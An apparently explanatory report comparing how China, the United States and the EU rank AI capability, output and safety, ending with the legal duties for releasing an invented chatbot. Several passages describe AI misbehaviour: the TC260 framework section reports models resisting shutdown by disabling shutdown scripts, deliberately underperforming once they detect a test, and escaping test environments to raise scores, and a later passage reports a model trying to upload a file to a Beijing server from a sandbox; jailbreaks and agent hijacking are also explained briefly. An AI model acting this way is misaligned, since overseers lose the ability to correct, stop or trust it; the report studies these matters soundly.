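# Performance and safety in the AI policies, companies and models of China, the United States and Europe

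## What it means to say that a country has a philosophy of AI

The United States, China and the European Union regulate and promote artificial intelligence in different ways. Commentators often summarize the difference by saying that Americans build AI for capability, the Chinese for control and practical use, and Europeans for safety and rights. A national "philosophy" of AI, in this sense, is a ranking of aims. Every government would like AI systems to be powerful, useful and safe, so describing its philosophy means saying which of these aims it would give up last.

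### Bradford's typology and Li's objection

In *Digital Empires*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2024) calls the American way of governing the digital economy market-driven, the Chinese way state-driven and the European way rights-driven. American policymakers trust markets, distrust government and expect the state to step in mainly for national security. The Chinese government wants technological dominance, social stability and control over what citizens say to one another. For years it regulated its technology firms loosely, and in return they did much of its surveillance and censorship. European lawmakers start from fundamental rights, including dignity, privacy and free speech, and think the state must steer the digital economy to protect them.

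Writers on AI have adopted the scheme almost unchanged. *AI Governance in China* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has "three digital empires" in its subtitle, and TRENDS Research's *AI Global Trends Navigating AI Development Toward Shared Progress* (2026) uses the same division but replaces "rights-driven" with "value-centric". After the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) wrote that America and China both favour rapid advance, America through private firms and China through state-backed projects, while Europe takes a cautious regulatory path.

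Bradford argues that when aims conflict, each government tends to fall back on its founding principle: markets in the United States, state control in China and users' rights in Europe. The claim can be tested, and it allows for exceptions, since Bradford concedes that none of these principles always prevails. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose project had support from Amazon and Microsoft, starts from a similar premise. It finds the same aims in every jurisdiction it covers: preventing harm, protecting rights, promoting innovation, industrial policy, managing AI's effects on the economy and society, and national security. The jurisdictions differ only in how they rank these aims, and the rankings can change.

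But the everyday phrase implies more than Bradford claims. "Market-driven" does not mean "capability first", since buyers may prefer a cheap or dependable system to a more capable one. "Rights-driven" does not mean "safe" either, because a law can protect job applicants from biased hiring software and do nothing about a model that helps someone write malware.

Wenlong Li raised a different objection in 2026, which Xiaotong Sun summarises in the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. Li finds such typologies valuable but thinks they overlook much of what happens inside each regime, where domestic groups fight over the rules, enforcement departs from the formal text, and industry and regulation shape each other.

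The clearest domestic dispute over AI policy is in the United States, between the federal government and the states. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The states have kept legislating. California passed a transparency law for frontier developers, New York passed a law on incident reporting, and Illinois passed a law requiring AI labs to submit their safety practices to an independent audit. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as a coordinated set that moves American regulation closer to the EU's AI Act. Any account of "the American philosophy" of AI therefore depends on whether it is based on federal policy or on the laws of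 states such as California.

Europe better illustrates the gap between a law's text and its enforcement. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed delaying most of them to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. China illustrates how regulators and industry interact. Its market regulator used competition law to protect a leading domestic developer when it acted against the makers of counterfeit DeepSeek websites, as the University of Turku post recounts.

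The types can also become outdated. In *Digital Empires: A Response to Book Reviews* (2025), Bradford wrote that the United States was moving away from its own market model through export controls and other state-driven policies, and that the greatest threat to the European model might be Europe's "dwindling internal commitment" to it. CERRE likewise places federal policy under Trump closer to the Chinese model, and says Bradford's 2023 book "already appears dated".

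None of this refutes Bradford. Sun compares the two views and finds that each regime kept to its broad approach through early 2026 while also behaving as Li describes. But a default that shifts within one presidential term is a philosophy only in a weak sense. It describes how central governments tend to settle trade-offs at a given date, and companies may act differently.

The book's three-way division also leaves open who can build the technology. A review published by IGCC, the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, objects that the division gives more weight to the power to regulate technology than to the power to produce it, where Europe lags. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which compares eight jurisdictions, scores policy separately from computing power and economic size, so a country's large stock of chips does not raise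 its policy score.

### Capability, operational output and safety

Much of the confusion in national comparisons comes from treating three priorities as one. Capability is what a model can do at its best, which developers usually measure with benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Operational output is how much useful work AI does once firms, public services or armed forces deploy it. Safety can be defined for now as keeping a system from causing harm, though officials in Beijing and Brussels do not always mean the same harms.

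Take an invented hospital. Its present AI system gets 70 of 100 hard diagnostic cases right and drafts 200 discharge letters a day. When testers hide 50 malicious instructions in its incoming mail, it follows 10 of them. Three vendors offer replacements:

- Vendor A's system gets 90 cases right. It drafts no more letters than the old one and follows just as many of the planted instructions.
- Vendor B's system diagnoses no better and is no harder to trick, but it connects to the hospital's records, and staff get 600 letters a day out of it.
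- Vendor C's system matches the old one on diagnosis and letters, and follows one planted instruction instead of 10.

The hospital can buy capability from A, output from B or safety from C. A manager who looks only at the diagnostic score will conclude that there is no reason to choose B or C. Output and safety also affect each other. An easily tricked system will probably produce more bad letters if it writes 600 a day than if it writes 200, and a system that waits for a doctor's approval at every step gets less work done.

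Real product launches also mix the three. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese company made claims about each when it launched the model in November 2026. On capability, Alibaba published coding scores. On something close to output, it said the average cost of a task on its internal work test had fallen from $4.43 to $1.67, though that test does not measure work done in real offices. On safety, it said it had removed training data that would improve the model's skill at cyberattacks while keeping data for defence.

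Even capability cannot be measured by a single number. On one coding benchmark, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, scored 74.2. On another, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.6. Developers can also improve one skill while limiting another. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, improved its Kimi model's coding but deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

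Talk of "innovation" blurs the distinction between capability and output in the same way. CERRE points out that innovation properly includes an invention, its spread through the economy and some public benefit, but people who talk about promoting AI innovation usually mean only the invention. A government that funds bigger models and one that funds the use of AI in factories can both call their policies pro-innovation.

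### Government policy, company practice and model behaviour

A priority can appear at three levels. Government policy covers what a state orders, funds, forbids and enforces. Company practice covers what a developer trains for, tests, publishes and releases. Model behaviour is what a model does when given a request or a task. Many national comparisons go wrong by inferring one level from another.

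In early August 2026, Alibaba announced that anyone would soon be able to download its strongest model, Qwen3.8-Max (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). In November it kept that model's successor closed. The same company, under the same government, made opposite decisions about its flagship model within four months, so a general statement about China's philosophy of AI cannot explain both.

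Different evidence bears on each level, and each kind has a blind spot.

Official texts (strategies, speeches, action plans) show what a government wants others to think its top priority is. They take little effort to write, and most of them praise both innovation and safety. Readers can't learn from them what officials did afterwards.

Binding duties are better evidence, because complying with them costs money. But the existence of a duty does not establish that any model became safer. Legislators can postpone the duty, as the Commission proposed, regulators can leave it unenforced, and companies can meet its formal requirements without changing their practices.

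Companies' own disclosures are the main source of information about their practices, and the companies decide what to include. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published a risk-management framework in December 2026 with conditions for releasing its most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The framework publicly commits DeepSeek to a procedure, but it does not prove that staff will hold back a model that fails. A lack of disclosure is just as hard to interpret, because a company may run tests and never publish them.

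Test results are the most direct evidence of how a model behaves, but they hold only for one version of the model, in one set-up, on the prompts the testers chose, and they do not show why the model acted as it did. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere, a competitor of Alibaba, said that an open Alibaba model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Even if Cohere's account is right, the test alone cannot show whether the attempt came from a state demand, a company's design or an accident of training data.

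### Terms and developers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. That level rises as new models are released, and people disagree about which models qualify. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 ranked in the top three worldwide on a major benchmark in June 2026. Whether that ranking makes it a frontier model depends on how much weight one gives the benchmark.

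A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026) describes as "the values that help AI systems make decisions". An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back.

Safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use, can be built into a model or added around it. Developers build model-level safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests or by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. System-level safeguards operate around the model, such as a filter that screens questions and answers, or staff who close abusive accounts. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't get the provider's filters, and can often weaken the refusals with further training.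 DeepSeek's framework therefore requires its staff to test open-weight candidates without service-level safeguards, because outsiders could run them that way. The difference also complicates comparison, because a tester who downloads one model and reaches another through a company's website is comparing a model alone with a model plus its filters.

Attackers get around safeguards in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, for example by presenting a request for malware as a scene in a novel. Agent hijacking is an attack on the user of an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as sending email or running programs. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, like the planted messages in the hospital's mail. A model can resist one kind of attack well and the other badly.

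Developers report on such tests in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards and usually appears at release. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold.

Comparisons of the three regions keep returning to the same dozen developers.

| Home country | Developer | Main models | Weights |
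|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic | Claude | Closed |
| United States | OpenAI | GPT | Closed, with some smaller open models |
| United States (laboratory based in London) | Google DeepMind | Gemini | Closed; the smaller Gemma models are open |
| United States | Meta | Llama | Open for Llama |
| United States | xAI | Grok | Closed, with some older versions open |
| China | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V series | Open |
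| China | Alibaba | Qwen | Mixed; Qwen4-Max is closed |
| China | Moonshot AI | Kimi | Open |
| China | Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | GLM | Mostly open |
| China | Tencent | Hy (formerly Hunyuan) | Several open models |
| China | MiniMax | M series | Several open models |
| France | Mistral | Mistral | Mixed |

Chinese developers tend to release their models' weights. Moonshot released the weights of its flagship model in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and TechNode also reported that Zhipu had released those of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, in August. American developers mostly keep their strongest models closed. So if a test finds that Chinese and American models behave differently, the difference may be due to how the models were released, and whether country explains anything beyond that is a separate question.

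Europe has a single row in the table. EU institutions write rules largely for models that American and Chinese companies build, and most of the evidence about how European developers behave is about Mistral.

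## Three meanings of AI safety: loss of control, political security and fundamental rights

People disagree about which harms a safe AI system must avoid. Researchers at American AI laboratories mostly worry about catastrophes, Chinese officials include threats to the political order, and EU lawmakers also want to protect individuals from discrimination and other violations of their rights. These meanings overlap but sometimes contradict one another, and a model that is safe in one sense can be unsafe in another.

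### Catastrophic misuse and loss of control

At American laboratories, AI safety usually means preventing harm on a very large scale. The harm could come from catastrophic misuse, such as someone using a model to build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, or from loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The two risks need different remedies, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps when the danger comes from the user but does little if the model itself pursues something its developer never intended.

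California's transparency law for frontier developers contains an unusually exact version of this meaning. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A hiring program that wrongly rejects 10,000 women would not meet this definition.

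The concern extends beyond the United States. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence commissioned by the British government. About 30 countries, including China, nominated advisers to it. The first edition, from January 2025, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It also takes a broader view than California's legislators did, counting bias as a malfunction alongside loss of control and covering privacy and job losses.

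### Anquan

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. On the title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the word becomes "safety" in the English title and "security" in the name of the publisher, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. The translation newsletter ChinAI avoids the choice by writing "safety/security".

Chinese speakers also use the word anquan for seat belts and food, and it isn't political in itself. Its political meaning comes from President Xi Jinping's "holistic" view of national security, which treats political security, meaning Communist Party rule and the survival of the political system, as the foundation for every other kind. In AI policy, anquan therefore covers whether a system works reliably, whether attackers can break or abuse it, whether it leaks data, and whether it produces or spreads content that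 threatens political stability.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out the political part at length in an essay of September 2026. Chen invokes Xi's doctrine in the opening paragraph, which appears in 财新's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), a report by the news outlet Caixin. The essay then names six risks, which a Chinese financial site lists in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026):

1. Political security. Hostile forces can use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours cheaply. By June 2026, Chen notes, more than 500 million people in China were using AI products.
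2. Cyberattack. Chen cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that attackers can now find and exploit software flaws on an industrial scale.
3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign intelligence services use AI to gather data, and some Chinese users process sensitive information with foreign AI products.
4. Technological monopoly. Certain countries hold others back with export controls and closed models.
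5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can amplify bias, personal data is open to abuse, and it is hard to say who is responsible for an automated decision.
6. Warfare. AI is changing how armies identify targets and make decisions, as in the US-Israeli war on Iran.

Loss of control is not one of the six headings. Bias appears as a problem of social governance and public order, whereas a European lawyer would start with the person it harmed.

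TC260 published its framework in the same month, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Loss of control is prominent in the framework. The preface notes that AI has begun to improve itself, and raises the question of whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control and always keep AI under human control. Xi had used the same phrase at the World AI Conference in July, according to the state news agency Xinhua (新华社) in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026).

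The framework also has a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, which describes problems familiar to American safety researchers: models that resisted shutdown by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script, models that deliberately did worse once they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

But the framework lists a great many anquan risks, including algorithmic discrimination, training data that leads a model to output illegal information, robots that injure people and foreign restrictions on chip exports, and TC260 calls the promotion of innovation the first priority. It is also guidance that companies do not have to follow. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous edition as an articulation of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. Version 3.0 is also good evidence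 of how they understand these risks, but much weaker evidence of what the Party will enforce. State television's report on version 3.0, 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), covers contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components but not loss of control.

A major state-affiliated Chinese think tank, apparently the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, accepted that loss of control over highly advanced AI is a risk but called it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. TC260's separate 90-page report on AI agents has a similar emphasis. The newsletter's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that the report deals mostly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures, though it also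 includes ways for people to intervene.

TC260's Framework 3.0 expresses more alarm. It lists threats to human survival among the risks that call for prompt measures, and calls for research into shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. Chen's essay, published the same month, has no heading for loss of control, so Chinese institutions evidently differ over how much weight the risk deserves.

### Health, safety and fundamental rights

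The EU's AI Act aims at a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. "Safety" here has the same sense as in product law, where a lift or a toy must not injure anyone. The fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter, such as privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression. In the Act's terms, a biased hiring tool is therefore a problem of fundamental rights rather than safety, even if some Europeans call it "unsafe".

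The European meaning of safety covers harm to a single person. If a program rejects an applicant because of her sex, she has suffered a harm of the kind the Act exists to prevent, even if nobody else notices. California's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, starts at 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

EU officials have also largely adopted the laboratories' meaning. The Commission's 2025 code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models covers loss of control, cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. Campaigners also combine the two sets of concerns. In their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), the nonprofits CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect warn that AI could escape human control and, in the next sentence, that it could lead to systematic human rights violations.

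The European meaning of AI safety, which centers on fundamental rights, is really the EU's, and Britain has moved away from it. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

### Lee's argument: safety against speed, control against speed

Channing Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank concerned with American competitiveness. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while the main Chinese debate sets control against speed. Americans disagree about how fast frontier capabilities should advance, given how well people can evaluate and secure them. Chinese officials want AI to spread quickly through the economy but worry that its spread will weaken the Party's command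 over information, data and social order.

Lee maps the two sides, "imperfectly", onto the bureaucracy. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC are on the side of control, while the National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology are on the side of speed.

Lee's clearest evidence is Chen's essay. Chen starts with political security and proposes stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but not a slowdown in AI development.

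Chen's starting point is unsurprising, though, because the minister runs an intelligence service that also polices domestic politics. Half of the list (cyberattack, espionage and warfare) could have come from an American intelligence chief. The essay gives the security ministry's view, and Lee's own map of the bureaucracy implies that other ministries will have different views.

Framework 3.0 fits Lee's argument less well. Lee acknowledges that the CAC's framework recognises loss of control, and claims only that loss of control is not the party-state's immediate concern. The think tank's medium-to-low ranking supports that claim, but the framework's preface counts against it because it raises the question of human control before the framework lists any risks.

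Political control and loss of control over AI are also less separate than the argument suggests. The Party could not control an AI system that no human can control, so a government preoccupied with its own authority has good reason to fear one. Confidence that it could stop such a system may keep that fear low. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo imagines Beijing responding to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up the people responsible. TC260's examples of models that disable their own shutdown scripts are a reason to doubt that a shutdown would always succeed.

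Chinese writers often deny that there is a trade-off. The law professor 邹 (2026), in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, writes that development is not the opposite of anquan and that anquan does not obstruct development. This is the official formula, so the "debate" is partly Lee's reconstruction from what different ministries do. Officials who repeat the formula may still disagree about priorities in private.

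Lee's description of the American side fits the laboratories better than the government. Lee reports that several American AI leaders renewed calls for a slowdown in September 2026, while President Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy". To some extent, then, Lee is comparing American researchers with Chinese officials. Comparing American researchers with Chinese researchers gives a different picture.

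### The Chinese frontier-risk community

A small group of Chinese researchers works on the same risks as the American laboratories. Their best-known work is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published in July 2025. The framework draws on the laboratory's "AI-45° Law", the principle that capability and safety should advance at the same rate, which would form a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other.

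A red line marks a level of risk that nobody should accept, and a yellow line below it serves as an early warning. A developer can deploy a model that is below the yellow line, in the green zone, and keep monitoring it. If the model is between the lines, in the yellow zone, the developer must strengthen its safeguards and control who gets access. If the model crosses the red line, the developer must suspend development or deployment. A model that can help an amateur with a few steps of making a dangerous virus, but not enough of them to finish, might be in the yellow zone. A model that could help the amateur finish would be in the red zone.

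The laboratory tested models against these lines in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It covered seven areas, including cyberattack, strategic deception and self-replication, and found no model past a red line, though most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Those results are now well out of date. Concordia, which runs its own monitoring platform, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. According to AI Safety in China, by August Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

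Neither organisation can stop a company from releasing a model. Lee judges that the frontier-risk community, in which Lee also includes the Ministry of Science and Technology, has far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. CnAISDA is China's counterpart to the American and British testing institutes, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that it faces substantial challenges at home. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, will in effect replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

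The community has limited authority, but two problems its researchers study, AI systems deceiving testers and resisting human instructions, now appear in Framework 3.0. This does not prove that the community influenced the framework, because TC260 attributes its examples to industry reports, and its drafters could have read about the same incidents in American publications.

### Four hard cases

The differences between the three meanings are easiest to see in particular cases.

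| Case | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Anquan | EU health, safety and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent resists shutdown | Failure | Failure | Failure where people must be able to intervene |
| A model helps with a cyberattack | Failure if the damage could be very large | Failure | Failure if people or essential services suffer |
| A hiring system is biased | Usually no failure | Failure | Failure |
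| A chatbot will not discuss Tiananmen | No failure | No failure; a frank answer would be one | Possibly a failure |

Laboratory researchers regard an agent that resists shutdown as a small instance of loss of control, even if it was only trying to finish a harmless task. TC260 agrees, though such behaviour does not clearly fit any of Chen's six headings. The AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stop it, because someone's health or rights may depend on their intervention. A European regulator would therefore be much less concerned than a researcher about an agent that resists shutdown while sorting holiday photos.

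All three meanings can also count help with a cyberattack as a failure, but they use different criteria. The laboratories ask whether a model gives attackers abilities they would otherwise lack, so a clumsy phishing email would hardly count. California's definition is narrower still and probably excludes attacks that a person directs throughout, since its clause on expert help covers only weapons and its clause on cyberattacks requires a lack of human oversight. Chen worries about attacks on China's own critical infrastructure. An EU official would probably think first of the patients in a hospital whose computers have stopped working.

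EU lawmakers classed recruitment software, such as the biased hiring system, as high-risk. More surprisingly, TC260 also lists algorithmic discrimination as an anquan risk, while California's definition of catastrophe leaves it out. Americans do have laws against discrimination in hiring, and many AI companies test for bias, but they tend to call this a matter of fairness or civil rights rather than safety.

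The meanings conflict outright over Tiananmen. Suppose a user asks a Chinese chatbot about the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, and the chatbot changes the subject. Nobody has lost control of the model, which is probably doing what its developer wanted, and no catastrophe follows. A laboratory researcher might call the response dishonest but would not usually call it unsafe. Under anquan, the refusal is a working safeguard, because Chinese rules forbid AI services from generating content that threatens state power or social stability.

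In Europe, the same refusal affects the right to receive information, which the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. It is less clear whether the refusal breaks any law, because the Charter binds EU institutions and member states but not private companies directly. A tester who counts refusals must therefore first decide whether this one raises or lowers the model's safety score.

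## What the law requires before an AI model is released

The duties that bind a company when it releases a model show which of these meanings of safety each government has turned into law.

Suppose three developers, in Beijing, Paris and San Francisco, are each ready to release the same chatbot to the public in their own country in early December 2026. The chatbot, an invented one called Heron, answers questions, writes code and makes pictures. Training it took 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and each developer earns more than $500 million a year. Each needs to know whom to notify, what to test, who can block the release and what the penalty is for breaking the rules.

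### China: a filing before launch

The first rules for the Beijing developer are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The Measures cover services for the public in mainland China. They exclude models that companies and universities build or use without offering them to the public, so the developer's staff could work with Heron for a year before the Measures applied.

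Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret that phrase broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.

The developer can do the assessment itself. TC260 explained how in a technical document of February 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in force since November 2025. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and asks Heron at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The developer also writes at least 500 questions that Heron should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Heron must refuse at least 95% of the first kind that it is asked. It may refuse no more than 5% of the second kind, many of which are about China's political system, history and culture, so a model trained to avoid the subject of China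 altogether would fail.

The developer sends the results, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the CAC, which passes the file to the national office. In Chinese administrative law a filing (*bei'an*) normally just notifies an authority, but here companies wait for the CAC to accept the filing before they launch. The Measures set no deadline for officials to respond, so the CAC can block Heron either by rejecting the filing or by not responding to it.

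If the developer launches anyway, regulators can suspend the service. They can also impose penalties under other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, which now allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases of failing to deal with banned content.

Some further duties depend on what Heron does. Since September 2025, developers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden marks in the file data. If Heron can play a friend or a lover, the rules on human-like companions also apply. AI Safety in China reported that those rules ban AI partners for minors. The CAC's December 2025 draft also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and for a person to take over when a user talks of suicide. Ethics rules in force since December 2023 require institutions doing research in sensitive fields to have an ethics committee. Under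 the same rules, outside experts must re-examine certain projects, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems used where people could get hurt.

Most of this law concerns content. The first group of the 31 risks is political content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to subvert state power or split the country. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The labelling rules are partly a measure against rumours and partly ordinary consumer protection, while the rules on AI companions mostly protect users' mental health.

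Dangerous capabilities get much less attention. Nothing in the list of 31 risks requires the developer to measure how much Heron would help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. An early TC260 draft of the document advised developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help with weapons, but set no pass mark. The ethics rule on autonomous systems comes closest to a binding check. TC260's Framework 3.0 covers these dangers at length, but it is voluntary.

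On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could apply to training and internal use, which the 2023 Measures do not cover. The announcement itself imposes no duties, so the Beijing developer does not have to act on it in December.

### The European Union: assess the risks yourself

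The AI Act treats the Paris developer's trained model, Heron, as a general-purpose AI model, which has its own chapter in the Act. The chatbot built on Heron is an AI system, and the developer's duties for it depend on how it is used. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It classes others, including recruitment and credit scoring, as high-risk and requires testing, documentation and human oversight for them. Providers must disclose that chatbots and image generators are AI, and they have almost no duties for most other software. The same rules would bind the San Francisco developer if it sold Heron in Europe, because the Act applies to providers wherever they are based, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

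The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning its capabilities could do serious harm across the EU. Heron's training used 30 times that many. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, which could be well before training ends. The provider then has to evaluate the model, attack it in tests to find weaknesses, reduce the systemic risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

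The details of how to do this are in the July 2025 code of practice, not in the Act itself. A developer that signs the code writes a safety framework, decides in advance what level of risk is acceptable, tests the model for the four large-scale dangers listed in the code, such as loss of control, and gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model at release. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

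No EU authority has to approve Heron before launch. The European Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but only after finding a reason to act. It can fine a model provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that began as a Commission proposal in November 2025, determines which of these duties apply in December 2026. Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and it took effect on 27 July. The law firm Steptoe notes that it did not change the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025 under the original timetable in *Article 113, EU AI Act*, which delayed only the article on fines for another year.

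| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and marking AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | In force; the grace period on marking for older systems ended on 2 December |
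| Bans on AI tools that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 | In force |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The new bans affect Heron because it generates images. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, they take effect on 2 December 2026, days before the imagined launch. A developer breaks the law if it sells a tool intended to make the banned images, or if its general tool will foreseeably and repeatably produce them and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions, such as filtering outputs or training the model to refuse. The fine is up to 7% of turnover or €35 million. European legislators added this duty, one of the Act's strictest, in a law meant to reduce the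 burden on companies.

The delay to the high-risk rules is more serious than it looks from the dates. Legislators blamed late standards and slow national authorities, and said they did not mean to lower the level of protection. But if an employer uses Heron to sort job applications in the spring of 2027, a rejected applicant will have none of the Act's high-risk safeguards and will have to rely on older data protection and discrimination law. The Omnibus also makes clear that once a developer has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling that type under the old conditions until it significantly changes the design. This gives a company whose hiring tool might not meet the high-risk rules a good reason to launch it by November 2027.

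The Act's other large gap is that it does not apply to systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If the Paris developer made a version of Heron only for the French armed forces, that version would be exempt. Selling it to hospitals as well would bring it under the Act, because its purpose would no longer be exclusively military.

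### The United States: state disclosure and a federal request

The San Francisco developer would have had to report to the federal government in 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect training plans and safety test results from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in Order 14179, he directed officials to review their actions under the old order and undo any that stood in the way of American AI dominance. In December 2025, Order 14365 set up the task force that challenges state AI laws in court. It also required the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found too onerous, and states with those laws could lose some broadband money.

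An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's transparency act still binds the developer. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places stricter duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part in them. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. California doesn't require a particular test, and its officials cannot block the release.

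New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to Heron's launch. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and raises the penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. The bill that legislators first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version negotiated with the governor dropped that ban.

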